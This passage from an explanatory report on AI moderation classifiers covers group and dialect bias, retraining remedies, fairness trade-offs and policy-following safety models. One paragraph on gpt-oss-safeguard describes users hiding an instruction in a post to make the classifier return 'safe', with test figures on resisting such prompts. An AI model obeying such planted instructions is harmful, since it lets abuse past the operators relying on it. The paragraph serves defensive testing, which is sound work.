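An invented scenario doesn't prove why a model flagged something, so the researchers also tested the effect of topic directly. Before each of 5,000 harmless comments, they put a short introduction that placed it in a discussion about a given topic. Compared with a neutral introduction, one about politics raised the false-positive rate by 0.3 points for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.9 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Mentioning Republicans raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate by 1.2 points, and mentioning Democrats raised it by 0.4. The topic does affect the verdict, but even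 the largest effect is only 58 extra mistakes in 5,000 comments. These models are also old, so an operator should repeat the test before spending money on a remedy.

Some mistakes have little to do with a group's name. Wang and Song found that false positives on sentences about gay people came mostly from reclaimed slurs and words with a second, innocent meaning. Adding more neutral sentences about gay people to the training data would do little to fix these. Equalising error rates across groups would also not help with counter-speech, which MiniMax misjudged about equally often for every group. Bernard describes a more promising approach from a team at Johns Hopkins University, which found that commercial models confused counter-speech with the speech it opposed in at least 15–20% of cases and that prompting them to reason step by step reduced this substantially.

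### Rebalancing the training data

If a classifier is biased because a group's name is correlated with abuse in the training data, the developer can count the harmful and harmless examples that mention each group, add harmless ones where they are scarce, retrain the model and repeat the audit. The harmless examples can come from the platform's archive, paid writers or the communities concerned.

PlayStation's engineers had an LLM expand past moderation data into more varied text, with a balance of toxic and harmless mentions of each protected group. They also set separate measures for each group and kept people involved at every stage. According to Bernard, this lowered the false-positive rates that affected minorities without a corresponding rise in missed abuse. This is the company's own account, and Bernard gives no figures.

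Generated text can introduce faults into the training data. Kath and colleagues describe research in which LLMs tended not to write some kinds of abuse, which would leave gaps in the data. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, used models altered to write toxic text freely, but these kept repeating a small set of insults. Systems trained on this text to rewrite abuse politely performed up to 30% worse than systems trained on human writing. The study didn't test moderation, but a classifier trained on only a few insults will probably miss others. Generated text is therefore safer for filling a shortage of harmless examples, as at PlayStation, than for supplying abusive ones.

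A classifier trained on too little local language needs more local text. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a version of Llama Guard 3 fine-tuned on 16,267 prompts from Taiwan, about 7% of them unsafe. The prompts came from conversations with a Taiwanese chatbot and posts on a local bulletin board, and contained slang, political terms and mixtures of Mandarin and Taiwanese Hokkien. At least two people labelled each prompt that automatic screening had flagged as possibly unsafe. An LLM also turned harmless prompts into harmful ones to provide more unsafe examples, and people checked the results.

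F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, was 0.289 higher than the original Llama Guard's. The false-positive rate was about 0.2%, compared with about 3.9% for the strongest rival, a reduction of 94.9%. This is a large gain for a modest dataset and one graphics card. However, Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint had already scored most of the dataset's safe prompts as low-risk. The false-positive rate is likely to be higher on safe prompts about sensitive subjects, which are the ones users complain about.

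### Adding identity-swapped examples

Identity swaps can be used for training as well as testing. The developer copies each training example that names a group, replaces the name with those of other groups, and gives every copy the original label. The model is then trained on the same sentence with the same label for every group, so the name no longer helps it to predict the label. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) proposed this method in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*. The developer needs a list of group names and labelled examples that contain them, but no new labels.

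The main danger of swapping the groups named in a sentence is that the old label may not fit the new version. Sturman, Joshi and colleagues at Google encountered this problem in *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble* (2024) when they swapped the groups in a request for a cool LGBTQ+ bar. Asking for a "cool straight bar" can suggest a wish to keep gay people out. They used an LLM to look for such cases and, after a manual check, removed 43 of about 16,000 examples.

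Their method also works on classifiers that the operator can't retrain. They trained a very small model to combine the scores of three existing classifiers into a new score. They measured the average score it gave each group's safe and unsafe examples, then retrained it with extra copies of examples from the groups it had scored least accurately. The variance of hate scores within sets of swapped sentences fell by 66%, which means the typical spread of scores fell by about 42%. The hate score for a question about advice for someone coming out as gay fell from 0.50 to 0.02. A measure of accuracy across all thresholds fell by only 1.8% on the original test set.

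In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) found a larger drawback. They took 2,649 Dutch posts that named a social group, used four methods to make copies with the group swapped, and retrained a Dutch language model on each set. They then measured how much the model's verdict on short template sentences changed with the group named, with 0 meaning no change.

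| Training data | Harmless templates | Toxic templates |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Swaps chosen by how probable the sentence is | 0.001 | 0.20 |
| Swaps from a hand-made dictionary | 0.003 | 0.28 |
| Swaps by an LLM, free choice of group | 0.011 | 0.26 |
| Swaps by an LLM, from a fixed list | 0.001 | 0.32 |

Group bias almost disappeared on harmless sentences but got worse on toxic ones with every method, so how well a group was protected from abuse depended more on which group it was. Averaging over both kinds of sentence hides this, because the average improved in all four cases.

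Bauer and colleagues suspect that unrealistic swaps, such as "coming out as young", added noise. Their other results point to a further explanation. The original model caught 91% of offensive posts but correctly passed only 72% of acceptable ones, while the retrained models caught 80–81% and passed 81–84%. The original model flagged so readily that it caught most toxic sentences whichever group they named. Once the models flagged less, their false-negative rates could vary more between groups. A developer who uses this method to reduce over-flagging should therefore check the false-negative rate for each group before releasing the new model.

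### Group-balanced sampling and GroupDRO

Sometimes a developer has only a few examples from a neglected group and can't get more. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a group that makes up 1% of the data has very little influence on the result. Models learn from small batches of text, and in group-balanced sampling the developer fills each batch with equal numbers of examples from every group, so the model sees the rare examples repeatedly.

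GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, also changes what the model minimises. It gives each group a weight and raises the weight of the groups on which the model is doing badly. After each batch, the weight $q_g$ of group $g$ changes as follows:

$$q_g \leftarrow q_g \, e^{\eta L_g}$$

$L_g$ is the model's current loss on the group, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, and $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change. The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2. With $\eta = 0.5$, their weights become 38% and 62%, so the next training step focuses more on the second group. Both methods need a group label for every training example.

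Kim, Choi and Kim had GPT-5.4 rewrite 4,616 prompts in African American, Chicano, Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican English. Existing filters made opposite mistakes on these rewrites. NSFW-T wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in Standard English, but 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. OpenAI's endpoint seldom flagged harmless prompts in any variety, but it caught only 25.4% of harmful prompts in Jamaican English, compared with 30.0% in Standard English. Making a filter more lenient towards dialect would reduce wrongful flags but let more harmful prompts through.

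Kim and colleagues then trained their own filters using DistilBERT, a small language model that NSFW-T also uses. They kept the amount of training data fixed and varied how much of it was in Standard English. The table shows the average gap in false-positive rates between the dialects and Standard English, in percentage points.

| Share of Standard English | Ordinary training | Group-balanced sampling | GroupDRO |
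|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.5 | – | – |
| 99.5% | 5.2 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| One-sixth (all six varieties equal) | 0.0 | – | – |

At 99.5%, group-balanced sampling produced nearly all of the reduction in the gap and GroupDRO's extra weighting added almost nothing, so Kim and colleagues credit the sampling. But the results varied so much over ten training runs, with standard deviations of 5.6 to 6.8 points, that even the fall from 5.2 to 3.0 could be chance.

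The evidence that data matters is much firmer. About 40 dialect prompts, 1% of a training set of about 4,150, were enough to close the gap even with ordinary training. Real speech will probably require more, because GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing, and a filter may have needed only a few examples to learn GPT-5.4's patterns. The harmful and harmless prompts also came from different collections, which may have made them easy to tell apart, as the accuracy of close to 100% suggests.

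The same small model gave much less encouraging results on real comments. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) trained DistilBERT on 160,000 comments from news sites in three ways: ordinary training, reweighting (which gives examples from small groups more weight) and GroupDRO. The first four rows show how many points higher the error rate was for comments that mention a group than for those that don't.

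| | Ordinary | Reweighted | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 19.9 | 21.7 | 20.5 |
| Black people | 16.7 | 22.8 | 14.7 |
| Gay or lesbian people | 16.5 | 12.6 | 13.7 |
| Muslims | 9.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Harmless comments on gay or lesbian people scored above 0.99 | 0% | 4.3% | 2.1% |

Neither method came close to removing the gaps. Each group had fewer than 300 test comments, so differences of a few points mean little. Reweighting did improve how some comments ranked by score. Harmless comments about Muslims scored below toxic comments that named no group in 91% of pairs, up from 82%. But reweighting also reduced how often toxic comments about white people scored above harmless comments that named no group, from 95% of pairs to 83%.

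The most worrying damage is in the last row. After ordinary training, no harmless comment about gay people, Muslims or white people scored above 0.99, but with both alternatives some did. One comment condemning "the Nazi scum in Charlottesville" went from 0.88 to 0.99. A platform that automatically removes posts above 0.99 would have left it up before the change in training and deleted it afterwards. GroupDRO also made the model's confidence a much less reliable indicator of whether it was right, which matters to any operator who escalates uncertain cases. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports a similar drawback on one test dataset, where GroupDRO corrected about half of the minority examples that the model had misclassified but lowered its confidence and its accuracy on the majority.

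The dialect and comment experiments probably differ because the bias had different causes. Kim and colleagues' filters lacked one kind of text, which a few examples supplied. In Surana's data, group names were correlated with toxicity, and reweighting gives more weight to the few harmless examples without adding new ones to weaken that correlation. A developer with data like Surana's first needs new harmless examples that mention those groups.

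### Fine-tuning for equal outputs on paired texts

Swapped or translated texts also allow a more direct method. The developer takes two texts that should get the same verdict and penalises the model for scoring them differently. Garg and colleagues called their version counterfactual logit pairing, after the logit, the raw score that a model turns into a probability:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{ordinary loss} + \lambda \, |s(x) - s(x')|$$

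Here $s(x)$ and $s(x')$ are the raw scores of the two texts, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight equal scores get relative to accuracy. They found that the method made verdicts depend less on the group named without harming overall performance, although its effect on differences in error rates between groups varied.

The method needs pairs of texts that mean the same thing, and for dialects people usually have to write them. Two equal scores satisfy the penalty even when both are wrong, so if the model already misjudges one text in a pair, training may spread the mistake to the other.

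*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method on 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a version in Standard English. Models rated each version from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as rudeness, aggression and intelligence, rather than moderating it. They generally gave the African American English versions worse ratings. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions the rating it had originally given the Standard English one.

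When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap shrank for about half of the traits and grew for others, though the paper's introduction and results section are inconsistent about which traits improved. When the model rated both versions of a tweet side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. The first result is more relevant to moderation because classifiers usually judge one post at a time. According to the results section, the gap grew for rudeness and aggression, which are close to what toxicity scorers measure. Training for equal outputs is therefore unproven as a remedy for dialect bias in moderation.

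### Separate thresholds for each group

An operator who can't retrain a model can still give each group its own threshold. The operator measures each group's error rate on labelled posts at a range of thresholds, then picks the threshold for each group that brings its error rate closest to the others'. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) explains that, for several definitions of fairness, the most accurate classifier that meets the definition uses a separate threshold for each group.

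The theorem assumes that the classifier's scores are the true probabilities, but real scores are not. When Surana chose thresholds for each group, the gap for white people fell from 19.9 to 19.7 points and the gap for Muslims grew from 9.3 to 11.2. The classifier already scored most harmless comments near zero, but the harmless comments it wrongly flagged scored as high as real abuse, so no threshold could separate them from it.

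Equal error rates can also come from treating one group worse. In a worked example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the classifier wrongly flags group A more often than group B. Lowering group B's threshold makes both groups' false-positive rates 26.9%. Group A gains nothing, and the classifier wrongly flags more people in group B, although it also misses fewer violations in that group.

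The operator must also know which group each post belongs to. A list of names will often identify the group a post is about, but the operator usually has to guess the author's ethnicity or dialect. If the guess is wrong, the post gets the wrong threshold. People who learn that one group gets more leeway can also pretend to belong to it.

### Why the fairness goals conflict

Even a developer with unlimited data has to choose which rates to equalise. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains, Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that precision, the false-positive rate and the false-negative rate are tied together by the share of texts that break the rules. The equation follows from counting. Let $p$ be that share, PPV the precision, FNR the false-negative rate and FPR the false-positive rate. Out of all texts, the classifier correctly flags a share of $p(1-\text{FNR})$. For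 every correct flag there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of permitted texts, $1-p$, gives:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

Suppose 10% of posts about one group and 30% of posts about another break the rules, and a classifier has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 for both groups.

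| Per 1,000 posts | First group (p = 10%) | Second group (p = 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Break the rules | 100 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 80 | 240 |
| Wrongly flagged | 20 | 60 |
| Permitted | 900 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 2.2% | 8.6% |

The classifier is almost four times as likely to flag a harmless post about the second group as one about the first, although its precision and miss rate are the same for both. To lower the second group's false positive rate to 2.2% at the same miss rate, the classifier would need 94% precision for that group. If its precision stayed at 80%, it would have to miss 79% of the abuse. Precision, miss rate and false positive rate can all be equal across the two groups only if the groups have the same share of violations or the classifier makes no mistakes.

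So a company that calls its classifier fair and critics who call it unfair can both be right, because they are using different measures. The choice of measure should depend on what happens to flagged posts. If the platform deletes them automatically, equal false-positive rates across groups matter most, because each false positive wrongly removes someone's post. If a flag only sends the post to a reviewer, equal miss rates may matter more, since the reviewer can correct a wrong flag.

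Better classifiers reduce the conflict. With a precision of 0.95 for both groups and the same miss rate, the false-positive rates would be 0.5% and 1.8%, and the gap would shrink from 6.4 percentage points to 1.3.

### The objection that the standard itself is biased

Some critics, drawing on Marxist and feminist ethics, think all this work addresses the wrong problem. Measuring error rates means taking some standard of acceptable speech for granted. Toxicity datasets commonly define toxic comments as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, a standard these critics think reflects the manners of the white middle class. An activist who swears at a politician violates it, but someone who calmly argues for excluding migrants may not. A classifier could apply this standard with identical error rates for every group and still silence mostly people who have reason to be angry. The critics would rather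 judge moderation by whether people with little power can take part in public debate on equal terms.

The arithmetic above supports part of this. The share $p$ depends on who labels each group's posts as well as on the posts themselves. If labelers mistake one dialect for rudeness, they will count more of its speakers' posts as violations, and flags on those posts will look correct. The model would then learn their prejudice even from balanced data.

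Many harms don't depend on the disputed standard. Asking how to support a friend who is coming out as gay isn't uncivil by anyone's standard, and neither is describing an unmade bed in African American English. PlayStation stopped scoring praise for minorities as discrimination without first deciding how angry an activist may be. Developers can measure and reduce mistakes like these while people still disagree about the standard. This argument is convincing for neutral mentions of a group and for harmless dialect, but it fails for angry posts, where people dispute the rule itself.

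## Having the classifier apply a written policy

When people dispute the rule itself, as they do over angry posts, a developer can offer a policy-following classifier that applies each operator's own written rule to each post. This could make moderation less opaque, because users can read the standard that applies to them if the operator publishes it. It could also make room for different values, because two operators can run the same model with different rules, though someone still has to decide who writes them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) suggests that a gaming forum could look for posts about cheating and a review site could look for fake reviews.

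Both benefits depend on the model following the written policy. If it mostly applies ideas of harm that it picked up in training, the published policy misleads users and the operator's choice of policy has little effect on the model's decisions. Several studies from 2026 test how closely models follow the policy they are given, with mixed results.

### How gpt-oss-safeguard reaches a verdict

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Anyone can download the models, run them on their own machines and modify them.

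The operator sends the model a policy and a post. The model first reasons in writing about the rules that might apply and any exceptions. It then gives a verdict in the format the policy specifies, which can be a single digit or a more detailed record. In an example from OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the output for a post comparing a protected group to animals contains the verdict, the numbers of two rules and a one-sentence reason.

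OpenAI made the gpt-oss-safeguard models by further training its open gpt-oss models to reason from a policy. It gives more detail about how it trained Safety Reasoner, the internal tool whose approach it followed for gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI gave Safety Reasoner policies and content to label, and rewarded it when its label matched the judgement of human experts.

OpenAI did not directly train the reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can therefore contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model is supposed to interpret. A reviewer should check any rule the model mentions against the policy itself, though even a correctly quoted rule may not be what produced the verdict.

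The model takes the post as input along with the policy, so a user could hide an instruction in the post, such as telling the model to return "safe". OpenAI tested something similar in chat, where user messages tried to make the model say a phrase its operator had forbidden. The larger model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, both less often than the gpt-oss models they came from. OpenAI did not run this test on moderation tasks, so operators should test their own classifiers with posts that contain hidden instructions.

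### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI compared the models with Safety Reasoner, GPT-5 and the original gpt-oss models. In the hardest test, it gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as right only if the verdict was correct under every policy. The other two tests used public datasets.

| Model | Right under every policy | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
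| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 0.829 | 0.793 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 0.828 | 0.813 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 0.798 | 0.810 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 0.804 | 0.767 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 0.787 | 0.759 |

A score of 46.3% may be better than it sounds. If the test used five policies and mistakes under each were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each policy would get this score. With ten policies, it would need to be right 93% of the time. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used, so the column is useful for comparing models but doesn't show how often they misapply a single policy. The extra training added 14 points to the larger model's score and 12 to the smaller model's. The larger model is barely better, so most operators could start with the smaller, cheaper one.

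OpenAI has much less evidence on other languages. Its multilingual test asked exam questions in 14 languages, and at the highest reasoning setting the larger model answered 85% correctly in Spanish, 73% in Swahili and 60% in Yoruba. OpenAI points out that this test doesn't directly measure classification under a policy. A model that understands Yoruba less well will probably misapply a policy to Yoruba posts more often, but these scores don't show how much more often. OpenAI's bias test also measured question answering rather than classification. The models relied less on stereotypes than gpt-oss did, but OpenAI published no false-positive rates by group.

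OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate than its models, and that its models take too much time and computing power to check everything on a large platform. A written policy is therefore most useful when a rule is new or changes often, or when the operator has few examples of violations.

### Smaller and faster successors

Newer policy-following classifiers try to do the same job without the written reasoning. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe a model that the French company Mistral released in July 2026. It has 3 billion parameters and also reads images. The operator turns each rule into a yes/no question, such as whether a text promotes violence, and the model answers with one word. The score comes from the raw values $z$ that the model assigns to the two possible answers:

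$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

If "yes" gets 1 and "no" gets −1, the score is 0.88. The default threshold is 0.5, and the operator can move it.

To make Shieldstral attend to the question, Mistral trained it on the same text with different questions. For example, a text about a kidnapping might appear once with a question about kidnapping and the answer "yes", and once with a question about physical violence and the answer "no". A model that had learned only to spot harmful text would wrongly answer "yes" to the second question. On a test whose categories Mistral had defined separately from the training categories, Shieldstral reached an F1 of 0.913, compared with 0.941 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is nearly seven times its size. However, an LLM wrote the test texts, and violations were far more common in the test set than in ordinary traffic.

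The company Musubi released another small model, PolicyLM-1.7B, in October 2026. It reads the operator's policy and scores several categories at once. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) describes it as fast enough for live chat.

### Applying Bluesky's policy to real posts

The most realistic test of written policies uses Bluesky, a social network whose posts and moderation labels are public. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, September 2026) introduced ModerationBench, a set of 4,000 Bluesky posts. It contains equal numbers of randomly sampled posts, posts that Bluesky had given labels such as pornographic, rude or threatening, unlabelled posts that closely resemble the labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations. Two of the researchers labelled each post under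 Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements.

The researchers gave general models that read text and images four versions of the policy. The first contained only definitions of the labels (242 words), the second added the principles behind them, the third added detailed rules and exceptions instead, and the fourth contained all three (about 3,000 words). With definitions alone, the models flagged far more posts than people did. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. The exceptions probably explain much of this, because a bare definition of "rude" doesn't specify what to allow. Bluesky doesn't publish its human moderators' instructions, so the researchers took the detailed rules from Hive, whose software applies some of the labels automatically.

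With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 was the best model on the random sample, with an F1 of 0.60 (precision 0.55, recall 0.67). Bluesky's own system, which combines software and people, had an F1 of 0.22. The researchers judged 2.7% of the random posts unsafe, so a million posts would contain about 27,000 violations. The table applies each system's precision and recall to those violations.

| Per million posts | Violations caught | Violations missed | Permitted posts flagged |
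|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 18,100 | 8,900 | 14,800 |
| Gemma 4 | 18,100 | 8,900 | 25,000 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 16,700 | 10,300 | 21,300 |
| GPT-5.6 | 15,700 | 11,300 | 34,900 |
| Bluesky's system | 3,200 | 23,800 | 0 |

Gemini would find more than five times as many violations as Bluesky's system, but nearly half the posts it flagged would not break the rules. That many mistaken flags may be acceptable if a flag sends the post to a reviewer or adds a warning, but much less so if it deletes the post.

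These counts are rough because the random sample contained only about 27 unsafe posts. Catching 18 of 27 gives a recall of 67%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 48% to 81%, so the sample is too small to rank the four models by recall. The gap between them and Bluesky's system, which caught about three, is too large to be chance. But the zero in the last row is based on only about three flagged posts. In the set of posts that Bluesky had labelled, the researchers agreed with only 84% of the labels, so its system does flag some posts wrongly.

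The scores also measure agreement with the researchers' own reading of the policy. The researchers agreed well with each other, but none of the labels came from expert moderators, and nobody who labelled a post saw the conversation around it. Majumdar and colleagues did not test whether error rates differed between groups.

Guard models did much worse. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.14 on the random sample when applying its own list of harms, while Llama 4, the general model it is based on, scored 0.44 with Bluesky's policy. The comparison is partly unfair because the two models applied different policies, but Llama Guard 4 still scored only 0.24 when given Bluesky's. Training a model on one fixed list of harms seems to make it harder to steer with a different policy.

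Shieldstral's result is more surprising, since Mistral built it to follow different policies. It flagged 34% of the random posts and scored 0.13, compared with 0.35 for a general Mistral model. It caught 96% of the violations, so a higher threshold might have removed many of the wrong flags. It was also trained on single questions, which are very different from a 3,000-word policy. Its high score on Mistral's test is a poor predictor of how it handles a long policy and ordinary posts.

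Majumdar and colleagues also asked the models to quote the rules behind their verdicts on the posts that Bluesky had labelled. Gemma 4 never cited 50.3% of the policy's 177 rules, and Qwen 3.5 never cited 47.5%. The models did not necessarily ignore those rules, because half of the 177 belong to the part on general principles, some may not have applied to any of the posts, and a model can follow a rule without quoting it. But the test provides no evidence of how the models would apply the uncited rules, so an operator who cares about those rules needs test posts written for them.

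When Gemma and Qwen reached different verdicts, they also tended to cite different rules. On crude posts, Gemma often quoted the definition of "rude", while Qwen quoted the exceptions and allowed the posts. Two of the researchers then judged which model had decided better, and agreed with each other only slightly more than chance (0.27 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). So to fully understand the standard they face, users need to know both the published policy and which model applies it.

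### Whether the verdict changes with the rule

Most posts would get the same verdict under any sensible policy, so a classifier can score well without paying much attention to the one it receives. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested for this in September 2026 with a method called DECO. They had four LLMs judge the same texts under three separate rules:

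- **Appearance:** flag strongly offensive wording, but not mild, joking or quoted uses.
- **Intention:** flag texts whose author favours harm, but not criticism, quotation or neutral reporting.
- **Demonstration:** flag texts that themselves contain methods or details someone could copy.

The question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" breaks the intention rule but not the demonstration rule, because it contains no method. Llama 3.1 70B flagged it under both.

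Zhang and colleagues compare two rules at a time and count a text as correct only if the classifier gives the right verdict under both. Same-label pair accuracy is the share of correct texts among those that should get the same verdict under both rules. Different-label pair accuracy is the share among those that should get opposite verdicts. A classifier that ignored the rules would score zero on different-label pair accuracy because it would give each text the same verdict twice, while one that guessed at random would score 25%.

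The table gives the results for GPT-5.2. The first three columns show its recall under each rule, and the last two compare the intention and demonstration rules.

| Texts | Appearance | Intention | Demonstration | Same-label pairs | Different-label pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (public comments) | 94% | 33% | 75% | 99% | 29% |
| X-Sensitive (social media posts) | 89% | 38% | 20% | 98% | 39% |
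| OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | 94% | 90% | 67% | 85% | 53% |
| ToxicChat (chatbot prompts) | 96% | 73% | 65% | 59% | 17% |

GPT-5.2 caught nearly all the texts with offensive wording, but under the intention rule it missed about two-thirds of the violations in the first two datasets. On ToxicChat, its different-label score was below chance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was only 7%. A model that labeled every comment harmless would also score about 99% in the first row, because nearly all of those comments were harmless under both rules.

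The study's main weakness is its labels. GPT-4.1 scored each text from 0 to 10 on six features, such as offensive wording, approval of a harmful act and step-by-step instructions, and fixed formulas turned the scores into labels. Five people checked 200 of the texts. Their majority verdict matched the label for 82% of texts under the appearance rule, 84% under the intention rule and 98% under the demonstration rule. The five people agreed with each other only 71% of the time about intention, so some of the models' apparent mistakes there are probably reasonable disagreements.

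Bad labels can't explain the whole result, though. If 16% of the intention labels and 2% of the demonstration labels were wrong, a perfect classifier would still get about 82% of the different-label pairs right. The 75% recall for demonstration on Civil Comments is much less reliable. All four models scored either 50% or 75% there, which suggests that only a few comments broke the rule.

In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness with images. Their test, PolicyShiftBench, contains 265 images and 28 policies for settings such as medical education, journalism and family services. A photograph with nudity might be acceptable under the medical policy but not under the family one. Their policy shift score works like different-label pair accuracy. It pairs two policies that require opposite verdicts on the same image, and counts the pair as correct only if the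 classifier gets both verdicts right.

| Model | F1 | Policy shift score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.196 | 1.6% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 0.592 | 3.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.398 | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.578 | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.706 | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 0.769 | 72.1% |

The guard model GuardReasoner had a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but almost never changed its verdict correctly when the policy changed. An operator who compared only F1 would have chosen the model that barely responds to the policy.

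PolicyShiftGuard, the researchers' own model, learned from matched pairs of this kind. Its training included a penalty that is the reverse of the one Garg and colleagues used for group names. Their penalty pushed the scores of two texts together, whereas this one pushes the scores of one image under two policies apart:

$$\text{penalty} = \max\bigl(0,\; m - [\,s(\text{blocking policy}) - s(\text{permitting policy})\,]\bigr)$$

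Here $s$ is the model's score for "unsafe" and $m$ is the gap the trainer wants. If $m$ is 1 and the two scores are 2.0 and 1.7, the penalty is 0.7. Without the penalty, training on the same pairs lowered the model's F1 to 0.592. With it, F1 rose to 0.769.

Part of PolicyShiftGuard's lead comes from having trained on the kinds of policy used in half of the test. On the other half, Gemini had a higher F1 (0.742 versus 0.670), but PolicyShiftGuard still handled more of the pairs correctly. These results suggest that models can learn to follow a changing policy but need to be trained specifically to do so.

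### Costs and fixed-policy alternatives

A longer policy slows the classifier somewhat and can make it much more expensive to run. In the Bluesky test, Gemma 4 judged about 49 posts with images per minute with the full policy and 61 with definitions alone. At the slower rate, a million posts would take about two weeks on the same equipment. The commercial models cost more as the policy became more detailed. The total for all 4,000 posts rose from $26 to $49 for Gemini and from $17 to $63 for GPT-5.6. At Gemini's higher rate, a million posts would cost about $12,000.

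Reasoning in writing before answering can make a classifier much slower. When Song and colleagues had the small model Qwen3.5-4B do this, the time per image rose from 0.09 to 20 seconds. Its policy shift score improved from 4.4% to 17.8%, still far below the score of PolicyShiftGuard, which answered in a few words.

OpenAI reduces the computing power needed by having small classifiers pick out the posts that Safety Reasoner should examine. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power in some of its launches. Screening also limits how much the written policy matters, because rewording the policy can't recover violations that the small classifiers miss. If a small classifier passes on 90% of violations and the policy-following classifier catches 80% of those, the system catches 72% of all violations.

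In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) trained a model to do most of its reasoning in internal numerical states instead of words. It ran about 11 times faster than a model of the same size that reasoned in text. It still lists the numbers of the rules it classifies a post as breaking, but a reviewer can't read how it reached that result.

Some operators have years of past decisions but no clear policy, and they can give the model examples from those decisions instead of rules. Majumdar and colleagues gave the models ten typical posts for each label. Gemini's F1 was 0.59, almost the same as with the written policy, but it cost 2.7 times as much. Users would also have no written rule to read.

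An operator whose rules match a common list of harms may not need a policy-following classifier. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, November 2026) describes a model from the company Reflection that learned a 14-category policy in training and takes no policy text as input. The other models in the paper's comparison used 2 to 14 times as much computing power per item.

Iris's main advantage is that it catches more harmful content when few false flags are allowed. Ovalle and colleagues set each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe items. Iris then caught 78.6% of harmful requests to chatbots, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash caught only 46.6%, although their F1 scores were almost the same at default settings. A model that reasons first tends to end up nearly certain either way, so its scores cluster near 0 and 1, and raising the threshold loses many correct flags.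 This matters to any operator with a fixed number of reviewers, who can only check a limited number of flagged items.

The comparison favours Iris, because Reflection wrote both the policy and the test. On public datasets, after the researchers removed items that conflicted with their policy, the best general reasoning model did slightly better than Iris. Iris handles only English conversations with chatbots. An operator who disagrees with one of its categories can ignore the score for that category but can't redefine the category.

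Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has a fixed policy but gives operators a small choice in how to apply it. In addition to "safe" and "unsafe", it has a "controversial" label for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on which policy applies (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). Operators can treat this content as unsafe by using strict mode or as safe by using loose mode.

The setting makes a large difference. On ToxicChat, the largest version had an F1 of 0.828 in loose mode and 0.689 in strict mode. On Aegis, another public dataset, it had 0.760 in loose mode and 0.914 in strict mode. The people who labelled the two datasets evidently had different standards, and changing the mode brought the model closer to each.

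But the "controversial" label records disagreement between two models, not between people. The Qwen team trained the models on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that one was stricter than the other, and gave the label to items they classified differently. A post that offends one community and seems harmless to another could still be labelled safe if both models had learned the second community's view. The switch also makes the whole policy stricter or looser, so it can't help a forum that wants to allow swearing but forbid medical advice.

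### Writing and testing a policy

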